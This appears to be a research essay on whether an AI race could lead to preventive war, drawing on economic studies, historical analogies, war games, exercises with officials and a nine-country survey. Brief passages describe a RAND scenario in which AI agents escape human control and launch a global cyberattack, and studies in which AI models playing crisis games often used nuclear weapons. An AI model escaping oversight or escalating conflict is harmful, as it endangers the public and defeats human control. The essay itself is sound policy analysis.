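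Counting air strikes also leaves out quieter ways of hindering a nuclear programme. Georgia Tech describes a data set of nuclear scientists whom foreign governments captured, threatened, injured or killed. At least four countries targeted people working on nine national programmes. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* found an overall upward trend in preventive attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2023. There are so few cases that a handful of Israeli operations could account for much of the trend, but states have clearly not given up preventive attacks.

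### Lost income and elections

A country that mainly loses jobs to AI has little to gain from bombing a data centre, so the job losses could lead to war only by changing its domestic politics. There is good evidence for the first step, that economic shocks change how people vote. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, in *Going to Extremes* (2016), studied more than 800 elections in 20 democracies from 1870 to 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their vote by about 30% on average, so a party with 10% would rise to about 13%. Ordinary recessions had much weaker effects, and it is unclear whether a slow loss of office work would resemble a financial crisis or an ordinary recession.

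*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013), a study of 171 elections in 28 countries, found that long slumps did more political damage than a single bad year. Cumulative growth over several years predicted votes for right-wing parties hostile to democracy better than growth at the time of the election. The effect was largest where democracy was new, where such parties already existed, and in countries that had lost the First World War. Weimar Germany was an extreme case because it had all three features.

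Studies of trade and robots examine economic shocks that are more like AI. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), Colantone and Stanig compared regions of 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007, and found that regions whose industries faced more competition from Chinese imports moved further towards nationalist parties. With Anelli, they later found that people whose likely jobs were more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. These comparisons are fairly convincing evidence that the shocks changed how people voted, because the rise of Chinese industry and the spread of robots did not depend on how a particular region voted.

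None of this work measured what the winners then did abroad. A nationalist government in the Philippines or Poland might tax American AI companies, expel them or spend more on its army, but it might also be friendlier to the United States than its predecessor. AI could bring growth as well as job losses. Rendall and colleagues mention that faster growth might ease tensions and reduce conflict over scarce resources, though this would help a country little if the growth happened elsewhere.

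### Lost income and civil war

Evidence that economic shocks cause violence inside countries is more mixed. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Poor countries that farm without irrigation grow more slowly in dry years, so the study used rainfall to separate the effect of a bad economy on conflict from the effect of conflict on the economy. When growth fell by five percentage points, the risk of civil conflict in the following year rose by about half, for example from 20% to about 30%. Other economists have disputed how the study used the rainfall data.

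In *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (2014), Bazzi and Blattman studied falls in the world prices of developing countries' exports, a shock more like the loss of an outsourcing industry. They found no effect on whether new conflicts began, even for large shocks in countries already at high risk.

The effect of export prices on armed conflict seems to depend on the export. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin combined 46 natural experiments in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2021) and found no effect on average. But higher prices for crops that need many workers reduced fighting, because they give young men a reason to keep farming. Higher oil prices increased fighting, because armed groups can try to capture the revenue.

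By that logic, losing call centres should be worse than losing an oil field, because call centres employ many people. But a graduate who has lost a desk job in Manila is less likely to join a rural insurgency than a farm labourer is. In the Philippines or India, AI job losses seem more likely to bring down a government than to start a civil war.

### Leaders who want a distraction

A government in trouble at home might start a conflict abroad to rally its voters. The most striking support for this idea comes from *War Politics* (Hess and Orphanides, 1995), a study of the United States from 1953 to 1988. The chance that the country started or escalated a conflict exceeded 60% in years when the economy was doing badly and the president was up for re-election, compared with about 30% in other years. But the study covers only 36 years and counts many actions far short of war. Its findings also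 may not apply to other countries, since few have forces that can intervene anywhere.

In *Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes* (1997), Leeds and Davis looked beyond the United States to 18 industrial democracies between 1952 and 1988 and found no consistent link between a weak economy and starting disputes. A leader who wants to distract the public needs a believable enemy, and rivals who see the danger may avoid provoking that leader. Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis, which makes sense if defeat would remove them from power.

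*Rivalry and Diversionary Uses of Force* (Mitchell and Prins, 2004) partly reconciles these findings. It found that economic trouble made a state more likely to use force if the state already had a long-standing rival, but had little such effect otherwise. This would make India, with its long-standing rivalry with Pakistan, a greater concern than the Philippines. If AI wiped out much of India's software income, a government that wanted a confrontation could find one on the Pakistani border. The United States would be a much less useful opponent, even though its companies had taken the income. AI could then contribute to a war between two countries it had harmed, even if neither government cited AI as a reason.

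### Falling trade expectations

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland connects economic loss to great-power war more directly, arguing that trade keeps the peace only while a dependent state expects it to continue. Suppose such a state values open trade at 100 and being cut off at −50. If it thinks trade will stay open with probability p, the expected value of peace is 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50. If war is worth 10, the state prefers war once p falls below 0.4. Two equally dependent states can therefore make opposite choices between peace and war because only one of them expects trade to continue.

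Copeland tested this on about forty periods of great-power rivalry between 1790 and 1991 and argues that economic motives mattered in most of them. His evidence is more historical than statistical, because he had to judge from documents what leaders expected, and another reader could judge differently. Most of the cases also involve food, oil, raw materials and markets. A state that seized an oil field could pump from it, but one that captured a chip factory in Taiwan would have trouble running it without foreign machines, parts and engineers.

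American chip controls have lowered China's expectations since 2022, and the June cut-off lowered those of American allies. The allies are no more likely to fight as a result, because war is worth far less than 10 to a country that relies on the United States for its defence. China's case is more serious. In Copeland's framework, its effort to make its own chips has two opposing effects on the risk of war. Self-sufficiency reduces the harm from a cut-off, and if China would lose only 10 instead of 50, it would prefer war only when p fell below about 0.18. But a China that no longer needed foreign chips would also lose less by fighting, so the value of war might rise above 10.

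## Historical cases used as analogies

Writers on AI often return to a few well-documented historical cases, above all the early nuclear age, partly because minutes, cables and diaries sometimes show what leaders who chose war were afraid of. Statistics can link shifts in power to wars, but they rarely capture those fears. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the early nuclear age.

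Some scholars distrust such comparisons altogether. Echevarria (2015), in *Strategy and Arms Races*, mentions the view that 1914 offers few lessons because conditions have changed so much. Hatz is more hopeful, arguing that it is useful even to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ.

### Germany, the naval race and the Russian army

From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet to challenge the Royal Navy. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which made every earlier battleship obsolete, so both countries had to start again and Germany had a chance to draw level. But by 1914 Britain had about 29 ships of the new type and Germany about 17. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) cites this as a classic arms race, in which rivals spend more and more for little or no relative gain.

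Commentators who compare China and the United States with Germany and Britain usually start with the Anglo-German naval race. LSE's *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI-era Anglo-German rivalry?* argues that their history is outdated because most of it comes from books that Arthur Marder published in 1940 and 1961. The timing also fits the comparison poorly. The race was largely over by 1912, when Germany could not keep up and gave priority to its army. Two years later, Germany declared war on Russia and France, not on Britain.

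German generals feared how strong the Russian army would be by 1917. Its "Great Programme" would add nearly half a million soldiers by then, and Russia was using French loans to build railways towards its western border. Russia would then need about 18 days to mobilise, only a few more than Germany. The German war plan relied on Russia mobilising slowly, because most of the German army was supposed to defeat France in about six weeks before turning east.

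On 8 December 1912 the Kaiser met his military chiefs. According to an admiral's diary, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said that war was unavoidable, "and the sooner the better". Admiral Tirpitz, who had created the fleet, asked for a delay of eighteen months. This suggests that the naval race was not pushing Germany into war, since Tirpitz would then have been the one most likely to want war soon. According to the foreign minister's later account, Moltke asked for a preventive war in the spring of 1914 because Russia would finish arming in two or three years.

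Historians still disagree about how far this explains the war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* spreads responsibility much more widely, to include Serbia, Austria-Hungary, Russia and France. But the closing window mattered more than the naval race, which contributed indirectly by helping to push Britain towards France and Russia. That made German leaders feel surrounded.

A Gizmodo article about AI and nuclear war uses the case as an example of how dangerous the period before an expected shift in power can be. It says German experts thought Russia could defeat Germany within 20 years. This understates the pressure to act soon, because General Moltke thought he had only until 1917.

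Forecasts about AI also include dates. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes a May 2026 statement in which Anthropic urges American policymakers to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months and says that having such a lead by 2028 would be enormously advantageous. A Chinese general could see 2028 as Moltke saw 1917, as the year by which a rival would be too strong to defeat.

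The two cases differ in what each side could observe and do. A German attaché could count Russian regiments and railway lines. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* raises the question of how anyone would measure who is ahead in AI, and describes the precedents of the last century as unpromising guides. Moltke also had a plan that he thought might win, and his enemies had no nuclear missiles. Nobody can say whether his forecast was right, because Russia's 1917 revolution came after three years of the war he had wanted to fight early.

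### The American nuclear monopoly

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the world is entering a similar period because American companies have AI models that can break into most computer systems and China does not. He suggests that China may be considering "getting its retaliation in first". Its most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and the chipmaker TSMC. It might not need an invasion or a blockade to do this, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist.

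But in the late 1940s neither side attacked, even though some prominent people wanted the United States to, including, according to Gizmodo, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann. The military historian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American planners, who often wrote about it cryptically because it clashed with a strong American ideal of never striking first.

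The planners also had very few bombs. The United States had 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use, and a team of about 40 needed two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30–40% of Soviet industry, but did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. The attack also would not have stopped the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

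Nobody knew how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* reports that most experts expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build a bomb, while Vannevar Bush and General Leslie Groves, who had run much of the wartime bomb effort, guessed around twenty. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA wrote that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953.

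Moral objections and the fear of a long war in Europe probably helped keep the United States from attacking Soviet nuclear sites early in the Cold War. A shortage of bombs cannot be the whole explanation, because by 1950 the United States had about 300 and the Soviet Union had only a handful. That September an American general, Orvil Anderson, told a journalist that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites within a week if ordered to, and the air force suspended him.

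The Soviet Union was once in the position that Ferguson assigns to China today. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The historian David Holloway argues that Stalin expected Washington to use the bomb to put pressure on the Soviet Union and thought that any sign of weakness would invite more. In September 1946 Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide wars. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

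Ferguson writes that the United States showed striking self-restraint while it alone had the bomb, and that Xi may not want to rely on such restraint again. Stalin did not rely on it either, but he responded by copying the bomb instead of attacking the American programme. He had no realistic way to attack, since no Soviet bomber could reach the uranium plant in Tennessee and return. He also had a good chance of catching up, because spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given him the bomb's design. China can do more damage than Stalin could, through cyberattacks or a blockade of Taiwan. But it can also copy American AI, which makes copying more attractive to it than an attack.

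The main dispute is over how long an AI monopoly would last. Toby Ord, one of the writers Hatz reviews, infers from Soviet nuclear spying that even very tight security would leave rival AI teams close behind. But an essay published by the Lowy Institute says an AGI monopoly would last almost forever and be fatal for the loser. Nothing in the nuclear case supports this claim. It could be true only if the first AGI improved itself much faster than rivals could copy it, or if its owner used it to stop them.

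Other differences make AI more worrying. American leaders had a nuclear monopoly before they had many weapons, which gave everyone time to adjust. A country that built AGI could run many copies at once on chips it already owned. A rival would also find this harder to detect, because a newly finished AI model is unlikely to leave physical traces like those of a nuclear test. An essay for the Modern War Institute describes how British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive dust from the 1949 Soviet test on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence.

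### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. No country would be able to veto punishment for violations.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of the steps for controlling nuclear weapons. Under the American proposal, other countries would first accept inspections and stop their own weapons work, and the United States would give up its bombs only when the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy existing bombs before setting up controls. Each side wanted the other to become vulnerable first, which makes this a particularly clear example of the commitment problem.

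Two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll, which did not help the negotiations. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed because it could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is also in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead cannot look fair to its rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on American secrecy and domestic politics, and on the general worsening of relations. They also find the case somewhat encouraging because great powers seriously discussed giving up their best weapon, which they almost never do.

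Stalin might have refused any plan with inspections, because he wanted his own bomb and did not want foreigners travelling around the Soviet Union. The failure is therefore weak evidence that better terms would have worked, but stronger evidence about when agreement becomes possible. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when, as Boudreaux and colleagues point out, the two superpowers could already destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If AI follows the same pattern, a serious agreement will be hardest to reach while the United States is clearly ahead, which is also when China would most want one.

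### The oil embargo on Japan

Before the Second World War, Japan imported about 90% of its oil, mostly from the United States, the country its navy regarded as its main enemy. In ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the historian Michael Barnhart explains that Japanese army officers had studied Germany's defeat in 1918 and attributed it to dependence on imports. They decided that Japan must become self-sufficient and needed a larger empire to do so. The resulting war in China used up resources faster than conquest supplied them.

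Another historian, Nicholas Mulder, describes the American response in ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*. The United States restricted sales of scrap metal in 1940. In July 1941, as Japan pushed further into Indochina, President Roosevelt imposed new restrictions and left to meet Churchill. While he was away, officials including Dean Acheson tightened them on their own initiative until Japan could no longer use its money abroad or buy American oil. Britain and the Dutch East Indies joined the embargo.

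In 1941, delaying war would have left Japan with less oil and a weaker navy relative to the United States. Japan had enough oil for 18–24 months of normal use, according to BloombergQuint's *Japan’s Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump’s Huawei Ban*, and for much less if it fought a bigger war. In October the head of the naval staff told his colleagues that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour. Japan estimated that its fleet was about 70% as strong as the American one in 1941 but would be only 30% as strong by 1944, because Congress had funded an enormous number of new ships.

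Japan attacked Pearl Harbor even though its leaders expected massive retaliation and thought their chance of victory was low, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the raid, had warned that the United States would win a long war because of its industry. US State Department officials had fully understood Japan's weakness, but Barnhart says they concluded from it that Japan would never dare to fight.

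In 2023 the investor Ray Dalio applied the case to AI, saying that chips now are "like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023). *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defended the American chip controls but drew the same parallel. Mulder adds that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands are again restricting sales to an Asian power, though Japan has now joined them and the target is China. He does not claim that the situation is the same yet.

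The comparison is most useful as a warning about overconfidence. An American official who thinks China would be mad to risk a war over chips is reasoning as the State Department did about Japan in 1941. The comparison is much weaker as a forecast, mainly because chips, unlike oil, are not used up. Each week Japan waited in 1941, it used up fuel that it could not replace. A Chinese data centre that loses access to new Nvidia chips keeps its old ones and can add Chinese ones. China falls further behind than it otherwise would, but it does not face a known date when its data centres will stop working.

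Japan could also hope to seize the oil it lacked from Sumatra, and its troops captured the oilfields there in early 1942, though American submarines later sank most of the tankers. China could not get chips as easily by seizing Taiwan. In November 1941 Washington also asked Japan to leave Indochina and China, where Japanese troops had fought for years, whereas Washington has attached no demand for withdrawal to the chip controls.

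Denial can also end without an attack. In the summer of 1940 the United States briefly held back oil tankers bound for Spain. Franco, who was considering whether to join Hitler, understood the warning and stayed out of the war. Mulder points out that Spain was exhausted after its civil war and that Hitler had no oil to offer instead. He thinks this easy success made Washington too confident about Japan.

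The other case is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which Western countries kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc for more than forty years. ThePrint says CoCom helped secure the West's technological lead. The Soviet Union responded by smuggling, spying and manufacturing its own technology. CoCom resembles the chip controls more closely than the oil embargo does, because it withheld technology rather than fuel and its target had nuclear weapons.

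China depends on world trade far more than the Soviet Union did, so the resemblance is only partial. Dramatic language may also make the controls seem more like the 1941 embargo on Japan than they are. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for present policy, collects press descriptions of American sanctions on Huawei as a "lethal blow" that left the company "crippled". Huawei has since built one of China's largest AI data centres. Chinese leaders know this, which should make them less desperate than those headlines suggest.

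Denying a state a resource seems most likely to cause an attack when the state must end the shortage by a certain date and can seize what it needs. Chip controls currently meet neither condition. They could meet the first if Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States would reach AGI by a certain year and that the controls were the reason China would not.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

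Attacks on nuclear facilities are the nearest precedent for bombing a data centre, and the earliest ones were aimed at a threat that the attackers had overestimated. In 1943 Norwegian commandos and then American bombers struck a plant in Norway that supplied heavy water to German physicists. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on what AI researchers can learn from the Manhattan Project, explains that the Allies were not racing a serious German bomb programme, because Germany had considered a crash effort and decided against it. The losses from the attacks were small compared with the danger that the Allies imagined, but the programme they delayed was not close to producing a bomb.

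**China, 1963–64.** American satellites had photographed China's nuclear sites, and President Kennedy feared what Mao would do with a bomb. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then argued that a few Chinese bombs would change little, because American nuclear forces would still deter China from using them. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

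China tested its bomb a month later. The bomb used enriched uranium, though American analysts had expected plutonium, so a strike on the suspected plutonium site might have left the source of the uranium intact. The feared aggression did not follow, and President Nixon visited Beijing within eight years. But China, which had one bomb in 1964, now has hundreds of warheads and is America's main rival in AI. A supporter of preventive attack could say that Washington missed its chance, although a successful strike would probably have delayed China's program by a few years, at the risk of a war in Asia.

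In 1981, Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, a possible route to a bomb, in a single raid, and France never rebuilt it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, found that Saddam Hussein committed himself to a full weapons programme only after the raid. Iraq then moved the work to secret sites that enriched uranium, and by one Iraqi scientist's account, the staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. The programme ended only after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors dismantled it.

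**Iran, 2025 and 2026.** After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, President Trump said the bombs had obliterated them. In an early assessment, American intelligence analysts estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. The bombs wrecked many centrifuges, but inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Israel and the United States attacked again eight months later, which suggests they did not think the first campaign had been enough.

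A government that plans a short, limited strike cannot decide how the victim will respond. Iran could not strike the United States itself, but it hit data centres in the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats and a small number of drones and mines. Ferguson notes that American forces struck more than 2,000 targets in four days but had no effective response to the closure, and used up munitions that will take many months to replace.

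The largest difference from AI is that none of these targets had nuclear weapons at the time, while the United States and China both do. Nuclear programmes are also easier to see and to damage than AI programmes. The introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues summarises an argument by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that nuclear technology depends on observable facilities with few other uses, whereas civilian and military AI often do exactly the same things.

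Even so, each of these attacks only delayed the programme it targeted, and Iraq's grew afterwards. This suggests that attacks would be even less likely to stop AI, since a copied model is much easier to restore than an enrichment plant.

### States that industrialisation left behind

Mazarr quotes the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that a country with the only superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The Spaniards were also helped by tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic, so the analogy overstates the role of technology. The nineteenth century offers better evidence because it shows what many governments did when others industrialised first.

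General-purpose technologies did much of the damage in these historical cases. OpenAI's paper on AI and international security says that steamships and quinine, a malaria drug, extended the reach of European armies, and that the marine chronometer had earlier let European navies threaten countries previously safe from them. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that AI has more in common with electricity or the combustion engine than with a weapon.

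Qing China had the world's largest economy when Britain attacked it in 1839 to protect the opium trade. In January 1841 the Nemesis, an iron steamer that could move against wind and current, helped destroy eleven Chinese war junks near Canton in an afternoon. China had to give up Hong Kong, open five ports and pay 21 million silver dollars. It lost another war to Britain and France in 1860. It started to build modern arsenals and shipyards only after that second defeat, but officials who feared for the old order resisted deeper reform, and China lost a war to Japan in 1895.

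China never launched a preventive war against industrial Britain. Its government barely noticed the shift in power before British warships arrived, and by then it had no way to reach British factories. This fits the bargaining models, in which a state with almost no chance of winning accepts a bad deal. But defeat weakened the dynasty, and a civil war from 1850 to 1864 killed perhaps 20 million people. If AI leaves some states helpless, the violence may happen inside them or come from stronger states.

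Japan started in a similar position. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and it signed treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. Two regional domains, Satsuma and Choshu, fought back in 1863 and 1864. Western ships shelled them, and both concluded that they needed Western weapons. The two domains led the revolution of 1868, which brought in the Meiji government.

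That government sent missions abroad to find models to copy. In ChinaTalk's interview, Barnhart says the navy chose Britain and the army chose Germany. Reform helped Japan escape the unequal treaties by 1911, but Japan also used its new strength to attack China in 1894 and Russia in 1904. The war with Russia was partly preventive, because the Trans-Siberian Railway would soon have let Russia send far more troops east. A state that catches up can become a danger to its neighbours, even if it never attacks the countries that first humiliated it.

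The decline of Indian weaving is the closest case to what outsourcing countries now fear. India's weavers sold cotton cloth around the world until British machines made it more cheaply. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India's share of world manufacturing fell from about a fifth in 1800 to under 2% in 1900. India could not protect its weavers while they modernised, because Britain ruled it and kept its tariffs low. India can now set its own tariffs, but they would not help a software firm whose customers are abroad.

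How well these cases fit AI depends on how fast it advances and whether other states can buy it. Japan had about forty years to catch up, and British yards willingly sold it battleships. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spread gradually, as industrial technology did, other states could probably keep rough military parity and no leader would gain a decisive advantage. Horowitz's example of the aircraft carrier also suggests that followers can succeed by finding better uses for a technology. The Royal Navy at first saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships, while the Japanese and American navies used them as mobile airfields, which changed naval warfare.

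A middle power could follow Japan's example by using foreign AI better than its inventors do. This would not work if the leader kept its best models for itself, or if ten years of progress happened in one year. Most displaced countries would then be like the Qing court, which learned how far behind it was only when it was too late to respond. China itself would be safer than it was in 1841 because it can now retaliate with nuclear weapons.

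### The cases compared

The table scores each case on how well the worried state could see its rival's progress, whether an attack could destroy what it feared, how much it feared a permanent loss, and how badly the rival could hurt it in return. The scores are judgements made with knowledge of how the cases ended.

Fear of permanent loss was high in every case that led to an attack and in none of the others. The prospect of retaliation did not stop Germany or Japan, so it may not always deter an attack, though neither country faced nuclear weapons. For AI, the fear of permanent loss depends on whether Chinese leaders come to believe that they could not catch up after falling behind.

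| Worried state and its rival | Visible progress | Target an attack could destroy | Fear of permanent loss | Rival's ability to retaliate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | High | Medium | High | Medium | War |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium, in Europe | No attack |
| Japan and United States, 1941 | High | Medium | High | High | War |
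| United States and China, 1963–64 | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium, in Asia | No attack |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | High | High | High | Low | One air raid |
| Israel and Iran, 2025–26 | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Repeated air campaigns |
| Qing China and Britain, before 1839 | Low | Low | Low | High | No preventive war |
| China and United States over AI, 2026 | Low | Low for models, medium for chips | Uncertain | Very high, nuclear | No attack so far |

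## War games, surveys and forecasts

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival about to build AGI, so researchers can put people in that position in a game or a questionnaire, or ask forecasters how likely a war is.

### Races to AGI in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about an AI race, developed mainly at Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, divided into teams representing the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

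Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, such as a treaty or a blockade, and decides how to spend its AI research effort. It can keep its choices secret. All teams commit before seeing the others' choices, and a facilitator then works out the results, often with dice. The most advanced technology in the game is roughly equivalent to AGI.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that "in quite a few games" the losing side attacked to stop the leader from winning the race. They give no exact number, but elsewhere they write that races "often" led to military action by the loser. Their example is a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent to halt or steal Alphabet's project, so some of these attacks were closer to sabotage than to war. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. The American side also attacked when it was behind.

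Attacks usually began when one side believed a rival was about to deploy its AI system. Without a treaty that protected its independence, the losing side saw this as a threat to its existence and felt justified in attacking. China responded violently more often when two American companies raced each other and neglected safety. After running these games for four years, the facilitators had become much more worried that fears about AI could start a war.

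Conflict also arose over Taiwan. In about a third of the more recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards the island, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's factories. The seizures set American companies back considerably but did not stop AI development.

Espionage and cyberattacks were widespread, much as Root's model of mutual sabotage would predict. The facilitators found that building up cyber power was more destabilising than building up conventional forces, possibly because teams could do it in secret. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build AGI jointly, at least one team usually cheated. No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

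The rules probably encouraged some of this. A player who attacks in the last turn avoids the retaliation that a real president would have to live with. In repeated-game models of the AGI race, players hold back partly because they expect to deal with each other again, and that reason disappears when everyone knows the game is about to end.

The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. At least 21 games took place in Britain and none in China, though players in China may have joined the eight remote games. Many players worked in AI or were training to, and they may be more inclined than a typical politician to think that AGI would be decisive.

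Middle powers had no teams of their own. In early trials, actors that could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate its developers had few options and rarely changed the outcome. That description fits the Philippines better than the Netherlands or South Korea, which control chokepoints.

### Exercises with officials

RAND runs two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises in which players act as senior American officials advising the president. Girven, in RAND's newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which implies about 13 players per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations, including some for international partners.

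*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI, and asks for government support.

Players who thought that the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider steps that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the risk of preventive attack depends on what leaders believe about AGI.

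In another RAND scenario, AI agents that have escaped human control launch a global cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a separate report with the same main title, found over four runs that players needed to know who was responsible before they could choose a response. This is mildly reassuring, though there might not be time to find out in a real crisis.

Officials outside the United States have taken part in exercises too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals carried out cyberattacks using a model that the players' own government had funded. In the second turn, a rival company released an equally capable open-weight model with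 few safeguards, so restricting the first model no longer solved the problem.

The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's account of its model. They also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. A government this unsure seems more likely to hesitate than to attack, but the exercises included no hostile state and no option to go to war.

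No public study appears to have tested how Chinese or Russian decision-makers would respond to a rival's AGI project. In most games, Westerners play the Chinese government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that these players usually portrayed China as more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about AI safety. This finding shows how people in London or Oxford imagine Beijing would behave, which may or may not be accurate.

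### Games played by AI models

AI models can play thousands of war games cheaply and take any country's side. In a study from early 2026, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played both sides of a nuclear crisis. Tom's Guide's *We're doomed* reported that they launched nuclear weapons 95% of the time. That figure includes games in which one side used only a small battlefield weapon, so it does not mean that cities were destroyed in 95% of games.

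*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses the alarming headlines that such experiments have produced. Human players have behaved very differently. The political scientist Reid Pauly found that officials and experts who played American war games from 1958 to 1972 were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

A different flaw appeared in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an exercise about the Arctic for NATO defence attachés in which an AI model played Russia. The model tended to behave too rationally and could miss the effects of a leader's psychology or of political turmoil. A model that calmly weighs costs and benefits would be a poor guide to the decisions of Moltke in 1914 or Japan's leaders in 1941.

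*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared national security experts with players simulated by AI models in a two-move crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. The two groups made broadly similar choices but differed significantly on particular actions. AI players are therefore useful for finding moves that human planners have overlooked, but how often their games end in war is very weak evidence about real governments. It would be more relevant if leaders took advice from the same models.

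### Public opinion in nine countries

The best recent survey covers military AI in general, but not attacks on a rival's AI programme. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey by the polling company Ipsos of 1,000 people in each of nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

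The survey also measured attitudes to force, and two of its statements are relevant to preventive war: that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests, and that the respondent's country should do everything in its power, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. The table gives average scores out of 7.

| Country | All six military uses of AI | Autonomous lethal defence | War is sometimes necessary | Use force to prevent attacks |
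|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 4.98 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.06 | 4.39 | 5.31 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 4.87 | 4.15 | 4.88 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 4.65 | 3.60 | 4.50 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.42 | 4.53 | 5.03 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.31 | 5.04 | 5.01 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 4.15 | 3.43 | 4.60 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 4.22 | 4.38 | 5.55 |
| Britain | 4.61 | 3.89 | 4.77 | 5.35 |

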